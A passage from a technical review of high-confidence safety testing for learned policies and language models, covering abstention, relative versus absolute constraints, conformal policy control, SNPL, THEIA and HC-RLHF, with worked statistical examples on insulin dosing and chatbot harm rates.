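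A baseline that has only passed an earlier safety test may still be unsafe. If the clinic tested the current rule at δ = 0.05 and now tests a replacement at the same level, the probability that at least one unsafe rule passes its test can be as high as 10%.

For the patient whose current rule causes hypoglycemia on 9% of days, setting g(NSF) = 0 is correct under the relative constraint but not under the absolute one, because using it there would count the current rule as safe even though it exceeds the absolute limit.

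A newly diagnosed patient with type 1 diabetes has no earlier dosing rule to return to and cannot survive for long without insulin. Setting g(NSF) = 0 here assumes that someone will find a safe dose without the algorithm's help. Thomas and colleagues concede that in some applications "a decision other than NSF must be made", and that their framework may then not be viable. A company that has not yet launched a chatbot is better placed, because it can prevent harmful answers by not launching.

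Some systems have a fallback for decisions that can't wait. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) reports on two trials of digital health programs, Oralytics and MiWaves. If the Oralytics app lost contact with the algorithm, it followed the latest backup schedule stored on the phone. If the system could not build a schedule properly, it assigned treatment with probability 0.5 at each decision point. The Oralytics trial needed both fallbacks. They were responses to technical faults such as crashes and missing data, but a system would also need a way to proceed after a failed safety test. Random assignment may be acceptable for deciding whether to send someone a message, but it would be reckless for choosing between two doses of insulin.

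### Relative and absolute constraints

Keeping the current rule meets the relative constraint because c(θ₀) − c(θ₀) = 0, even if c(θ₀) is unknown. The guarantee therefore covers the rule the patient uses after every run, including runs that end in abstention.

Under an absolute limit, the probability that the patient ends up with an unsafe rule is

Pr(the algorithm returns an unsafe rule) + Pr(NSF) × (1 if the current rule is unsafe, otherwise 0).

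δ bounds only the first term. Suppose the current rule causes hypoglycemia on 9% of days and the algorithm abstains on 70% of data sets. With δ = 0.05, the patient ends up with an unsafe rule in 70% to 75% of runs, and the certificate still truthfully gives a failure probability of at most 5%. Lowering δ makes this worse if the stricter test leads to more abstentions.

An absolute limit can also block an improvement. If a candidate would cause hypoglycemia on 6% of days, a test against the 5% limit should reject it, which leaves the patient with hypoglycemia on 9% of days. A test of the relative constraint could accept it. But the relative constraint would also allow a rule that causes hypoglycemia on 8.9% of days, so its certificate is of little use to a doctor who considers 9% intolerable.

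The obvious fix is to define g(NSF) as g(θ₀), the true value for whatever stays in use. This changes nothing for the relative constraint. If the limit is absolute and the baseline is unsafe, however, every abstention counts as a failure, which brings back the problem of an algorithm that has to return a model.

A clinic can test the baseline and publish the result. This is easier than testing a new rule, because the patient was already following the current rule when the records were made. If 18 of 200 recorded days included hypoglycemia, and the days are independent, the exact binomial lower bound on the true rate is about 5.9% at 95% confidence. The clinic would then know that an abstention leaves the patient over the 5% limit. If only 4 of the 200 days included hypoglycemia, the upper bound would be 4.5%, and keeping the current rule would be reasonable.

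Some methods build the baseline into the search, so that they never need a separate output for abstention. The *Supplemental Appendix to "Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation"*, which concerns risk assessments for people awaiting trial, proves the safety of one such method in a single line:

V(π̃) = V_inf(π̃) ≤ V_inf(π_inf) ≤ V(π_inf).

V is the true value of a policy, and V_inf is its lowest value under any model of the outcomes that fits what is known. The two are equal for the baseline π̃ because its outcomes have been observed. The method picks the policy π_inf with the highest V_inf. The true value of π_inf is at least its worst-case value, which is at least the baseline's value, so π_inf can't be worse than the baseline. If every other policy has a lower worst-case value than the baseline, the method returns the baseline.

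The proof requires the baseline to be among the available policies and the true model to be among those considered. With finite data, the guarantee also loses some precision and holds only with high probability. Like any relative guarantee, it doesn't show that the baseline was a good way to treat people awaiting trial.

### Returning a model without a certificate

Another option is to return something anyway and say that it failed to qualify. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) trains control policies by imitating recorded runs of simulated robots, some of which were unsafe. The method ranks the runs by a learned score and looks for a cutoff above which at most 25% are unsafe. It tests candidate cutoffs in a fixed order on 200 labeled runs, with δ = 0.1.

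If no cutoff passes, the method estimates a conservative lower bound on the share of safe runs in the whole collection. It then keeps that share of the runs, taking those with the highest scores, and labels the selection uncertified. The method therefore still trains a policy when it abstains from certification.

The method certified its selection on 4 of 15 tasks, and the resulting policies all stayed within their safety budgets on average. Of the 11 tasks without a certificate, 8 also produced policies within budget and 3 did not. Those three don't violate the guarantee, because δ bounds only the probability of certifying a selection with too many unsafe runs. Haroon and Fleming make clear that the certificate covers the training data, not the policy trained on them. Labeling a selection as uncertified is useful only if whoever deploys the policy reads the label and has something safer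 to use.

### Limiting the distance from a safe policy

An all-or-nothing test can reject a new policy that would have been acceptable if adopted only in part. Prinster and colleagues' conformal policy control mixes the new policy with a safe one and uses data to decide how close the mixture may come to the new policy. It requires policies whose action probabilities are known.

Suppose a safe policy π₀ chooses among three insulin doses for similar meals, and a new policy π favors the largest dose because it controls high blood sugar better. The method sets a cap β and gives each dose a probability proportional to

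min(π(dose), β × π₀(dose)).

With β = 2, the largest dose gets min(0.60, 2 × 0.05) = 0.10. The other two keep their probabilities under the new policy, 0.10 and 0.30. These add up to 0.50, so dividing by 0.50 gives the final probabilities:

| Dose | Safe policy | New policy | Capped policy, β = 2 | Weight of a past record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 50% | 10% | 20% | 0.40 |
| 6 units | 45% | 30% | 60% | 1.33 |
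| 8 units | 5% | 60% | 20% | 4.00 |

A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy. The final division loosens the cap, so with β = 2 the largest dose is four times as likely as under the safe policy.

The data for choosing β come from the safe policy, so nobody has to try the new policy first. Each record's weight is the probability of its dose under the capped policy divided by its probability under the safe one. Suppose that over 1,000 meals under the safe policy, hypoglycemia followed 5 of 500 small doses, 9 of 450 medium doses and 5 of 50 large doses. The observed rate is 1.9%. Reweighting these records gives an estimated rate of 6.7% for the new policy and 3.4% for the capped one.

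The method then adds an imaginary record in which the next meal ends as badly as possible and has the largest possible weight, here 4. This raises the estimate for the capped policy to (34 + 4) / (1,000 + 4), or 3.8%. If the tolerated rate α is 4%, then β = 2 passes. The method tries caps in increasing order and stops at the first that fails. In steps of 0.5, β = 2.5 fails with an estimate of 4.2%, so the method uses β = 2. If even the smallest cap fails, it uses the safe policy.

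The system can choose a dose by rejection sampling. It draws a dose from the new policy and always accepts 4 or 6 units, but accepts 8 units only one time in six. After a rejection it draws again. Accepted doses follow the capped policy, and the system accepts about half of all draws. For small caps, drawing from the safe policy is more efficient. The procedure never calculates the sum used in the final division, so it is practical for language models, where nobody could add up the probabilities of all possible answers.

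### What conformal policy control guarantees

The guarantee limits the expected loss to

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration record is replaced. With α = 4%, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is just under 5%. The theorem assumes exact weights. With several rounds of policies these are too expensive to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

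Because this limits only the expected loss, an unlucky data set can still lead to a cap that is too loose, and no δ bounds how often this happens. Comparing their method with Seldonian algorithms, Prinster and colleagues write that "Neither guarantee type strictly dominates the other." They consider high-probability bounds more conservative but more protective against the worst outcomes.

They also distinguish certification from regulation, in which their method can make an unsafe policy safe to deploy by rejecting some of its actions. But they overstate the Seldonian certificate when they say that a returned solution satisfies its constraints with high probability, since δ bounds only the joint probability that a solution is returned and violates a constraint.

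Conformal policy control always deploys some policy, so abstentions cannot lower its average risk, but it assumes from the start that the safe policy's true risk is at most α. The patient who has hypoglycemia on 9% of days under the current rule has no such policy for a 5% limit, and falling back on that rule would break the limit here too. Prinster and colleagues suggest setting α loosely when little is known about the baseline. Raising α to 9% would restore the guarantee, but the absolute limit would then be close to a limit relative to the current rule.

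The first of the three main experiments used medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, split into separate claims, to test a related method that removes claims with low confidence scores. The average share of false claims among those the method kept was at or below every target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, including Learn then Test. This experiment did not involve controlling a policy.

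In the second experiment, a learner chose which records to add to its training data, and an artificial rule prohibited some of them. On three datasets, conformal policy control kept the rate of violations at the 20% target while prediction errors fell. In some cases the errors were lower than without any control.

In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem modeled on the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Limiting the infeasible share, even at levels above 60%, gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. Such loose limits make sense when a violation only wastes a trial. None of the experiments shows how the method would perform with a limit of 1% on serious harm.

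### Declining single cases

A system can also use the baseline only where the new policy is uncertain. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that choose between two treatments for each patient or decline to choose. This abstention applies to one patient at a time, and the algorithm still returns a policy.

During training, the reward for declining a case is the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus p. The reward for choosing the better treatment is that same average plus half the difference between their outcomes, so declining gives a higher reward when the difference is less than 2p. With outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.05, the policy should decline if the choice of treatment changes the expected outcome by less than 0.10.

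The algorithm doesn't need to estimate this difference for each patient. It finds the best policy on half of the data and collects all the policies that do almost as well. For each of these, it creates a version that declines wherever that policy disagrees with the best one. It then picks the version that scores best on the other half.

With the bonus counted, the bound on the shortfall from the best policy that always chooses shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. The usual rate without special assumptions is 1/√n. Four times as much data therefore cuts the bound to about a quarter instead of a half.

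To improve safely on a baseline, Sawarni and colleagues send every declined case to the baseline and test the combined policy as a whole. They create one candidate policy for each of k bonuses and use held-out data to calculate a lower confidence bound on each candidate's improvement over the baseline, with an error rate of δ/k per candidate. They return the first candidate whose bound is above zero. If none passes, the baseline stays in use for every case.

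Declining to override the baseline helps a candidate policy pass because patients who get the same treatment under both policies add no noise to the estimated difference. If the candidate overrides the baseline for only 20% of patients, and the noise per overridden patient stays the same, the margin of error is about 45% as wide as it would be if the candidate overrode the baseline for everyone. The candidate also keeps all of its expected improvement if overriding the baseline for the other 80% would have made no difference on average.

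In simulations with δ = 0.05, Sawarni and colleagues compared their method with two versions of the 2015 algorithm for high-confidence policy improvement and with a simpler method that tests only the policy with the best estimated value. With at least 1,000 records, their method found improvements most often and returned a policy worse than the baseline in at most 5% of runs. With 500 or fewer records, the simpler method did better.

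The test compares a policy with the baseline, so it protects patients only against a policy that is worse than the baseline on average. If the baseline is unsafe, every declined case still gets an unsafe treatment. The method also handles only two treatments. Sawarni and colleagues leave continuous doses, which an insulin rule would need, as an open problem.

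## How much usefulness a conservative test costs

A test that rarely passes unsafe models also rejects some safe ones. The baseline then stays in use even though a safe and perhaps better replacement was available. The company also loses some usefulness before the test begins, because it can't train on the prompts it reserves for testing and may choose a less helpful chatbot that is more likely to pass. The guarantee holds however large these losses are, so the certificate doesn't measure them.

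### Safe chatbots that fail

The shortest test for a 1% limit at δ = 0.05 uses 299 prompts and allows no harmful answers. A chatbot with a true harm rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes with probability 0.995²⁹⁹, or 22%, so the company would reject this safe chatbot 78% of the time. A chatbot with a rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, a chatbot would need a harm rate of about 0.035%.

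A larger test can allow some harmful answers and still keep δ at 0.05. The number of prompts needed for a power of at least 80% depends on how far the chatbot is below the limit:

| True harm rate | Prompts for 80% power (exact binomial test) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 473 |
| 0.5% | 1,941 |
| 0.9% | about 59,000 |
| 0.99% | about 6.1 million |

When a chatbot's true violation rate is just below the allowed limit, a gap one-tenth the size requires about a hundred times as many test prompts, so no practical test can reliably pass a chatbot that is only just safe.

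Lowering δ, as the company does when it divides δ among several tries, also reduces power. At δ = 0.01, the test needs about 3,100 prompts instead of 1,941 to reach 80% power for the chatbot with a rate of 0.5%.

When a test wrongly rejects a chatbot, the usefulness lost depends on what the company already has. The company loses little if its existing chatbot is nearly as helpful as the rejected one, but with no existing chatbot, it loses everything the new one would have provided.

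### The same task with different bounds

The choice of bound can matter more than the choice of δ. Suppose again that the limit is 1%, the true rate is 0.5%, δ is 0.05 and the company wants a power of 80%.

The exact binomial test needs 1,941 prompts. It allows 12 harmful answers, and the chatbot stays within that limit 82% of the time. A test with 2,000 prompts also allows only 12, so its power falls to 79%.

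Hoeffding's inequality needs about 66,000 prompts. Its margin at δ = 0.05 is 1.224/√m, and the standard error of the observed harm rate is 0.0705/√m. For the chatbot to pass 80% of the time, the gap of 0.005 between its true rate and the limit has to cover the margin plus 0.84 standard errors:

m = ((1.224 + 0.84 × 0.0705) / 0.005)² ≈ 66,000.

Almost all of this comes from the margin, which takes no account of how little the ratings vary.

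An empirical Bernstein bound estimates the variation from the data. For ratings between 0 and 1, one standard version is

U = x̄ + s × √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)),

where x̄ is the observed harm rate and s is the standard deviation of the ratings. The last term allows for error in s. It prevents the failure of Student's t on samples without harmful answers, where the margin is zero. Here such a sample needs 862 prompts to certify the 1% limit. For 80% power at a true rate of 0.5%, the bound needs about 5,600 prompts. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, use a version with slightly different constants, which would need about 5,900.

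A betting-based bound falls to the limit when the company's imaginary money in the game against a 1% harm rate reaches $20. If the true rate is 0.5%, the money grows fastest when the company stakes half of it on each prompt, and the chatbot then passes within a maximum of about 2,700 prompts 81% of the time. Because the company can stop as soon as the money reaches $20, it uses about 1,640 prompts on average, including the runs that reach the maximum without passing. The binomial test always uses 1,941.

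| Bound | Prompts for 80% power | Valid at any sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 1,941 | Yes, for yes-or-no ratings |
| Betting | Up to 2,700, about 1,640 on average | Yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | About 5,600 | Yes |
| Hoeffding | About 66,000 | Yes |

The differences grow as harm becomes rarer. If the limit and the true rate were both ten times lower, the binomial test would need about 19,400 prompts and the empirical Bernstein bound about 56,000, but Hoeffding's inequality would need 6.2 million. Hoeffding's inequality does much better when outcomes are common. With a limit of 50% and a true rate of 45%, it needs about 1,080 observations, while the binomial test needs a little over 600 and the empirical Bernstein bound about 1,600.

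A company that abstains after a Hoeffding test with 2,000 prompts has therefore learned almost nothing about its chatbot, because no chatbot could have passed. It should calculate the test's power before it pays for the ratings.

### Choosing a safer candidate than necessary

A good algorithm takes the safety test into account when it chooses a candidate, which can lead it to choose a less helpful one. Suppose the company has two chatbots. The first scores 90 for helpfulness and has a harm rate of 0.8%, and the second scores 80 and has a harm rate of 0.3%. Both are safe. With 2,000 test prompts, the first passes 19% of the time and the second 99%. If an abstention counts as zero, submitting the first gives an average helpfulness of about 17, and submitting the second gives about 79.

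The company should therefore submit the second chatbot and give up 10 points of helpfulness. The first would become the better choice only with a test of about 19,000 prompts. The safety constraint allows both chatbots, so the loss comes from having too little data to show that the first is safe. A benchmark that compares only the returned models would make the loss look like an effect of the constraint.

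Tests based on past records also favor candidates that resemble the current model. *Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes THEIA, a classification algorithm that limits how decisions influenced by a classifier's predictions affect people, such as how a loan decision affects an applicant's finances. The data come from an earlier classifier, so THEIA reweights them in the same way as conformal policy control.

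If the old classifier made a certain prediction for 5% of similar people and the new one makes it for 60%, each of those records gets a weight of 12. A few records then dominate the estimate, the margin widens, and the candidate fails the test. Weber and colleagues point out that this keeps THEIA from returning models with unreliable estimates. But THEIA may also reject a much better classifier because it differs too much from the old one.

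### Return rates in the 2019 experiments

In their *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues reported return rates as well as failure rates for a classifier that used the Brazilian student records to predict whether a grade average would be above 3.0. They set δ to 0.05 and ran 250 trials with varying amounts of training data.

They tested five definitions of fairness between men and women. Demographic parity compares the share of each group that receives a positive prediction, and disparate impact uses the ratio of those shares. Equal opportunity compares how often the classifier wrongly gives members of each group a negative prediction, and predictive equality compares how often it wrongly gives them a positive one. Equalized odds requires both error rates to be similar across groups.

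Two established fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, returned a classifier in every trial, but each produced classifiers that were unfair under at least one definition of fairness. The Seldonian algorithms abstained when they had little data and returned classifiers once they had more. Thomas and colleagues describe the amount of data needed as reasonable. They report no significant loss of accuracy and say the Seldonian classifier properly limited unfairness in every trial.

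As in the insulin trials, only the returned models are evidence about the conditional failure probability. If none of 250 returned classifiers failed, this probability would be below 1.2% with 95% confidence, but with only 25 the limit would be 11%. The algorithm mostly abstained at small sample sizes, so the results there are weak evidence about how often the classifiers it returns fail.

In the insulin simulations, caution delayed improvements to the patient's dosing rule. The Seldonian algorithm made no unsafe change in 200 trials and could improve the rule with 1 to 5 months of data. Thomas and colleagues gave a range of 3 to 6 months in their 2017 preprint.

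Each day provides one record, so 1 to 5 months is only about 30 to 150 records. That delay may be acceptable for a patient whose current rule works fairly well, but someone who often has dangerously low blood sugar could spend up to five more months on a bad rule. The algorithm relied on approximate bounds, and the patients were simulated. Thomas and colleagues present the experiments as a proof of principle and say that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

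### What happens as the data grow

Metevier and colleagues proved that if a fair decision rule exists and certain other conditions hold, the probability that their algorithm, RobinHood, abstains goes to zero as the amount of data grows. RobinHood learns from records of past decisions in which only the result of the chosen action is known. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it granted the loan.

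This property is called consistency. The proof follows the choice of a candidate and then the safety test:

1. For any fixed rule, the estimate of g approaches the true value and the margin shrinks to zero. The upper bound on g therefore approaches g itself. Doubling the margin when choosing a candidate doesn't change this.
2. Take a fair rule whose g is clearly below zero. With enough data, the algorithm predicts that this rule will pass and scores it by its estimated reward.
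3. A rule that is unfair, or too close to the limit, eventually gets a score below the reward of every rule. The algorithm therefore stops choosing such rules as candidates.
4. The candidate is now clearly within the limit. With enough test data its upper bound falls below zero, and the algorithm returns it.

There may be infinitely many rules, and some unfair ones could always look fair by luck. The proof therefore assumes that similar rules have similar scores, except for jumps at certain boundaries. Under this assumption, scores that are accurate on a fine enough grid of rules are also accurate for all the rules in between.

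The fair rule must also be strictly within the limit. A chatbot with a harm rate of exactly 1% counts as safe, but it passes an exact test at most 5% of the time, no matter how many prompts are used. If every safe model were exactly at the limit, the algorithm would keep abstaining however much data it had.

The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. For any fixed number of prompts, a safe chatbot can be so close to the limit that the test rejects it about 95% of the time. The company can't calculate the required number in advance, because it depends on the unknown harm rate. An abstention after 2,000 prompts could mean that no safe chatbot exists, that the algorithm didn't find one, or that the test was too small.

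The proof also assumes that the algorithm finds the rule with the highest score. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) objects that RobinHood uses black-box optimization, which tries out rules without using the mathematical structure of the problem, and that this is hard to apply to large, high-dimensional data. If the search keeps missing the fair rules, more data will not stop the algorithm from abstaining.

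Weber and colleagues extended the proof to THEIA. If some acceptable classifier is not exactly at the limit, the probability that THEIA returns an acceptable classifier goes to 1 as the sample size grows. The conditional failure probability therefore also goes to zero, but the theorem again gives no sample size at which it becomes small.

In one of their experiments, classifiers predicted whether young people leaving foster care in the United States would have a full-time job. The records were real, but a formula generated the later effects on each person. The constraints required the average effect on each of two racial groups to be no worse than under the existing classifier, with δ = 0.1 for each group.

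THEIA first returned classifiers when given 3.1% of the available data, and with 12.5% it returned one 90% of the time. Every classifier it returned met both constraints. If the return rate comes from the same 500 trials as the failure rate, none of about 450 returned classifiers failed, so the probability that a returned classifier fails is below 0.7% with 95% confidence. With little data, THEIA's classifiers were about 90% accurate, slightly less than those of the other methods, but the difference disappeared as the data grew.

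The other methods never met both constraints, but Weber and colleagues had set them to enforce ordinary definitions of fairness instead, so these failures don't show that THEIA's abstentions were necessary.

Weber and colleagues also varied how strongly the predictions influenced the later effects. The weaker the influence, the less often THEIA returned a classifier. With no influence, every classifier has the same effects as the existing one, so all are at the limit, the case the theorem excludes.

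### Choosing and testing on the same data

Cho and colleagues designed SNPL (safe noisy policy learning) to avoid the drawbacks of holding back test data. It is meant for companies that choose among many policies whose effects are small compared with the noise in the data. In that setting, a policy that looks safe on one part of the data often fails on the other, and correcting for every policy makes each test much harder to pass.

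SNPL uses all the data twice, but makes the first use imprecise on purpose:

1. For each policy, it calculates a lower confidence bound on how far the policy is inside each safety limit, and keeps the lowest of these bounds.
2. It adds random noise to that number and to the threshold for passing. A policy whose noisy number is above the noisy threshold goes on a shortlist.
3. When the shortlist is full or there are no more policies, it recalculates the bounds for the shortlisted policies without noise, at a slightly stricter error level.
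4. Among the policies that pass every limit, it returns the one with the best estimated result. If none passes, the baseline stays in use.

The noise allows testing on the same data because it limits how much any single record can affect the shortlist. Changing one record can change the probability of any shortlist by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number that the user sets. This idea comes from differential privacy, a field that uses noise to prevent published results from revealing who is in a data set.

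In their experiments, Cho and colleagues set ε to 0.1/√n, so with 12,000 records, one record could change the probability of a shortlist by less than 0.1%. The test then has to be only slightly stricter. By their formula, SNPL tests the shortlist at an error level of about 8.1% to keep the overall failure probability at 10%.

Most of the benefit comes from correcting for a shortlist of policies instead of all of them. The main experiment had 2,949 policies and two safety limits. Correcting for a shortlist of ten makes the main part of the margin about 28% narrower than correcting for every policy. Achieving the same reduction by collecting more data would take almost twice as much data.

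The experiment used a technology company's data on sending text messages to its users. The aim was to increase user retention, under the constraints that retention must not fall and message costs must not rise by more than 50%. With 12,000 records and bounds valid at any sample size, SNPL found an acceptable new policy in 99.3% of runs, while the best alternative returned a new policy in 34%. SNPL's average improvement in retention was 150% higher than the best alternative's, and SNPL had no failures.

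SNPL still relied on a data split. The company had used most of the roughly 1.2 million records to build the 2,949 policies, which left about 13,000 for testing with SNPL. Cho and colleagues also repeatedly drew samples from these records and used estimates in place of the true effects, so the experiment is less independent than a trial with new users would be.

The advantage depends on small effects. In simulations with larger ones, SNPL returned a new policy only about 20% of the time:

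| Number of policies | SNPL | Correction for all policies | Split, 75% for testing | Split, 25% for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19% | 63% | 47% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 54% | 51% | 22% |
| 2,500 | 20% | 54% | 51% | 21% |

When the effects are large, the ordinary correction reduces usefulness only slightly, and SNPL's noise can keep good policies off the shortlist. The last two columns also show that reserving 75% of the data for the test, rather than 25%, more than doubled the return rate and at least doubled the average improvement. A company with a clear favorite among its candidates probably doesn't need SNPL, because it can use most of its data for one test.

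### What an approximate test buys

Approximate bounds can increase the return rate much more than SNPL does. In the text-message experiment, Cho and colleagues also ran a version of SNPL whose guarantee holds only in the limit of very large samples. Judging by their reported gains, this version returned a new policy about 90% of the time with 1,000 records. The version valid at any sample size did so roughly 80% of the time with 8,000. Part of the difference comes from a more precise way of estimating a policy's effects rather than from the approximation.

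The approximate tests looked less safe with small samples. When a method that split the data used only 25% of it for testing, up to 44% of the new policies it returned violated a safety limit, although the tolerated failure probability was 10%. Cho and colleagues attribute this to using large-sample guarantees with 500 records or fewer. However, the 44% is a conditional failure rate, which excludes runs where the method abstained. If the method returned a new policy in fewer than 23% of runs, the probability that a run returned an unsafe policy was still about 10% or less, and the guarantee held. Without the return rate, readers can't tell whether the approximation failed or the method mostly abstained.

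For the chatbot, the trade-off can be calculated exactly. To pass a chatbot with a harm rate of 0.5% about 81% of the time, Student's t needs 1,265 prompts, a third fewer than the exact binomial test. At that size it allows up to 8 harmful answers, so a chatbot just above the 1% limit passes about 12% of the time. An exact test with δ set to 0.12 would also allow 8. Student's t therefore needs fewer prompts here only because its actual risk is higher than the certificate states. A company willing to accept a 12% risk should use the exact test and state that risk.

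Approximate tests are easier to justify when no efficient exact test exists. The weights used for past records can be very large, which makes bounds that hold for every distribution extremely wide. With 100 days of a patient's records, a test that uses an exact bound may never allow a change to the insulin rule. A designer can still measure the approximation's error by simulating candidates just over the limit, with realistic data and the planned sample size, and counting how many pass. The simulation would reveal an error as large as the one at 1,265 prompts, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, because real data may differ from simulated data.

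## Certifying a language model

In 2025, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues built HC-RLHF (High-Confidence Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback), a Seldonian algorithm for real language models. It uses the approximate test based on Student's t and limits the average harmfulness score instead of the share of harmful answers. A second learned model supplies the scores, so the certificate is only as reliable as that model's ability to recognize harm.

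### How HC-RLHF produces a candidate

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. With a single score, an answer can make up for being harmful by being very helpful. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, therefore scores the two qualities separately and limits the average harmfulness. HC-RLHF tightens the limit during training and adds a test at the end:

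1. Fine-tune a base model on examples of instructions and good answers. This gives the starting model.
2. Train a reward model on people's judgments of which of two answers is more helpful, and a cost model on their judgments of which is more harmful.
3. Train the starting model to earn a high reward while a pessimistic estimate of its average cost stays at or below a limit τ. The result is the candidate.
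4. Have the candidate answer held-out prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and compute an upper bound on the average cost. Return the candidate if the bound is at most τ, and otherwise return NSF.

The reward and cost models both use the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers to a prompt have costs c₁ and c₂, the predicted probability that people find the first one more harmful is

1 / (1 + e^−(c₁ − c₂)).

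A difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices.

The pessimistic limit in step 3 is

(average cost) + K(δ) × (standard deviation of the costs) ≤ τ.

Training turns this limit into a penalty whose weight, λ, rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while the model is within it. So the user doesn't have to find the right weight, which was the hard part in the simulation of job applicants. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and training makes the one with the better combined score more likely. A further penalty keeps the model close to the starting model, which preserves the quality of its language.

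The standard deviation changes how training treats extreme answers. In the gradient that Chittepu and colleagues derive, one more unit of cost on an answer with cost c carries a penalty of

λ × (1 + K(δ) × (c − μ) / s),

where μ is the average cost and s the standard deviation. With K(δ) = 0.5, the penalty doubles for answers two standard deviations above the average and vanishes for answers two below it. Further down its sign flips, so training slightly discourages answers that are unusually harmless. A standard deviation counts all spread as uncertainty, including spread in the safe direction.

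### Why training aims well below the limit

Without the pessimism, the test would reject most candidates. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the problem that Safe RLHF tries to solve, maximizing the reward under a limit τ on the average cost. It shows that whenever the limit forces a penalty on harmfulness, the best model has an average cost of exactly τ. A valid test at δ = 0.1 passes a model at the limit at most 10% of the time, so an algorithm that trained models to the limit and then tested them would abstain in at least 90% of runs.

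HC-RLHF's margin is generous. It is

K(δ) = 4 × t / √B + 2 × t / √m,

where B is the batch size in training, m is the number of test prompts, and t is the quantile from the t-test, about 1.3 in both terms here. Chittepu and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and 4,000 test samples, and their four processors together handled 128 answers per step. If B is 128, K(δ) is about 0.50, and nearly all of it comes from the batch.

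To pass the safety test, a candidate's observed average cost must be at least 1.28 / √4,000, or about 0.02, standard deviations below the limit. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, that margin is 0.2, while training aims for an average at least 5 below the limit. A candidate that meets its training target will therefore pass almost every time. The stricter training target sacrifices some helpfulness, since it excludes models with average costs between 0.2 and 5 below the limit, which could also have passed.

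### Thirty trials without a failure

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. To measure the failure rate, they ran 30 trials on the smallest model, each with 1,000 training samples, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none was unsafe when evaluated on a large held-out data set.

If the trials were independent, no failures in 30 would put the failure probability below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the promised 10%. With 28 trials, the limit would have been above 10%. But Chittepu and colleagues drew the training sets by bootstrap resampling from one collection of data, so the trials show how the results vary across samples from that collection. A new collection of prompts and preferences could change the results in ways these trials can't show.

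The trials also provide little evidence about the safety test, because it never rejected a candidate, and the algorithm would have returned the same 30 models without it. Since every run returned a model, the experiment also can't show how much the joint and conditional failure probabilities would differ if the algorithm often abstained. Checking the test would require submitting candidates known to be slightly over the limit and counting how many pass. At δ = 0.1, no more than about one in ten should pass.

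A second experiment varied the limit. For each of five values of τ, Chittepu and colleagues trained one LLaMA3.2-3B model with HC-RLHF and one with Safe RLHF, and checked whether its true average cost, as estimated from a large held-out set, met the limit:

| Limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

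We would expect this pattern if Safe RLHF aims at the limit and HC-RLHF aims below it, but it is weak evidence about failure rates. If HC-RLHF were equally likely to fail at every limit, five successes would show only that its failure probability is below 45%, with 95% confidence. Chittepu and colleagues say that a single trial is not enough to judge Safe RLHF's failure rate.

The missing τ in the printed safety test makes no difference in the 30 trials, where τ = 0, but it would matter at the four stricter limits. Readers can't tell from the experiment whether the software has the same error, because the table shows which models were safe but omits which ones passed the test.

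### Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF

HC-RLHF's models also did well on helpfulness. When both methods gave answers that the cost model classed as safe, the reward model preferred HC-RLHF's answer 70% of the time for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. These are the same reward and cost models that guided the training, so Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare the answers:

| HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF: wins / ties / losses | LLaMA3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
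|---|---|---|
| Overall, prompts from eight risk categories | 28% / 55% / 17% | 35% / 45% / 20% |
| Helpfulness, 100 test prompts | 55% / 15% / 30% | 57% / 14% / 29% |
| Harmlessness, 100 test prompts | 46% / 25% / 29% | 49% / 18% / 33% |

The advantage in helpfulness is too large to be luck in the choice of prompts, but the one in harmlessness is less certain. If the two LLaMA models were equally harmless, a split at least as uneven as 46 to 29 would occur about 6% of the time. The corresponding figure for Qwen is about 10%.

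It is odd that HC-RLHF, the stricter method, produced more helpful responses than Safe RLHF. Every model that meets HC-RLHF's training limit also meets Safe RLHF's looser one, so tightening the limit can't raise the best reward available. The gain in helpfulness probably comes from another difference in how the two methods train models, or from chance variation between training runs. It isn't a reason to expect a certificate to make chatbots more helpful.

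Follow-up work has not settled these questions. In 2026, some of the same researchers published two further methods, RAD and LARA. Both papers cite HC-RLHF, but their experiments include Safe RLHF as a baseline and omit HC-RLHF. The experiments mostly used models with 3 billion parameters, though the LARA paper repeats one analysis with 8 billion. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of HC-RLHF or a trial of it on a larger model.

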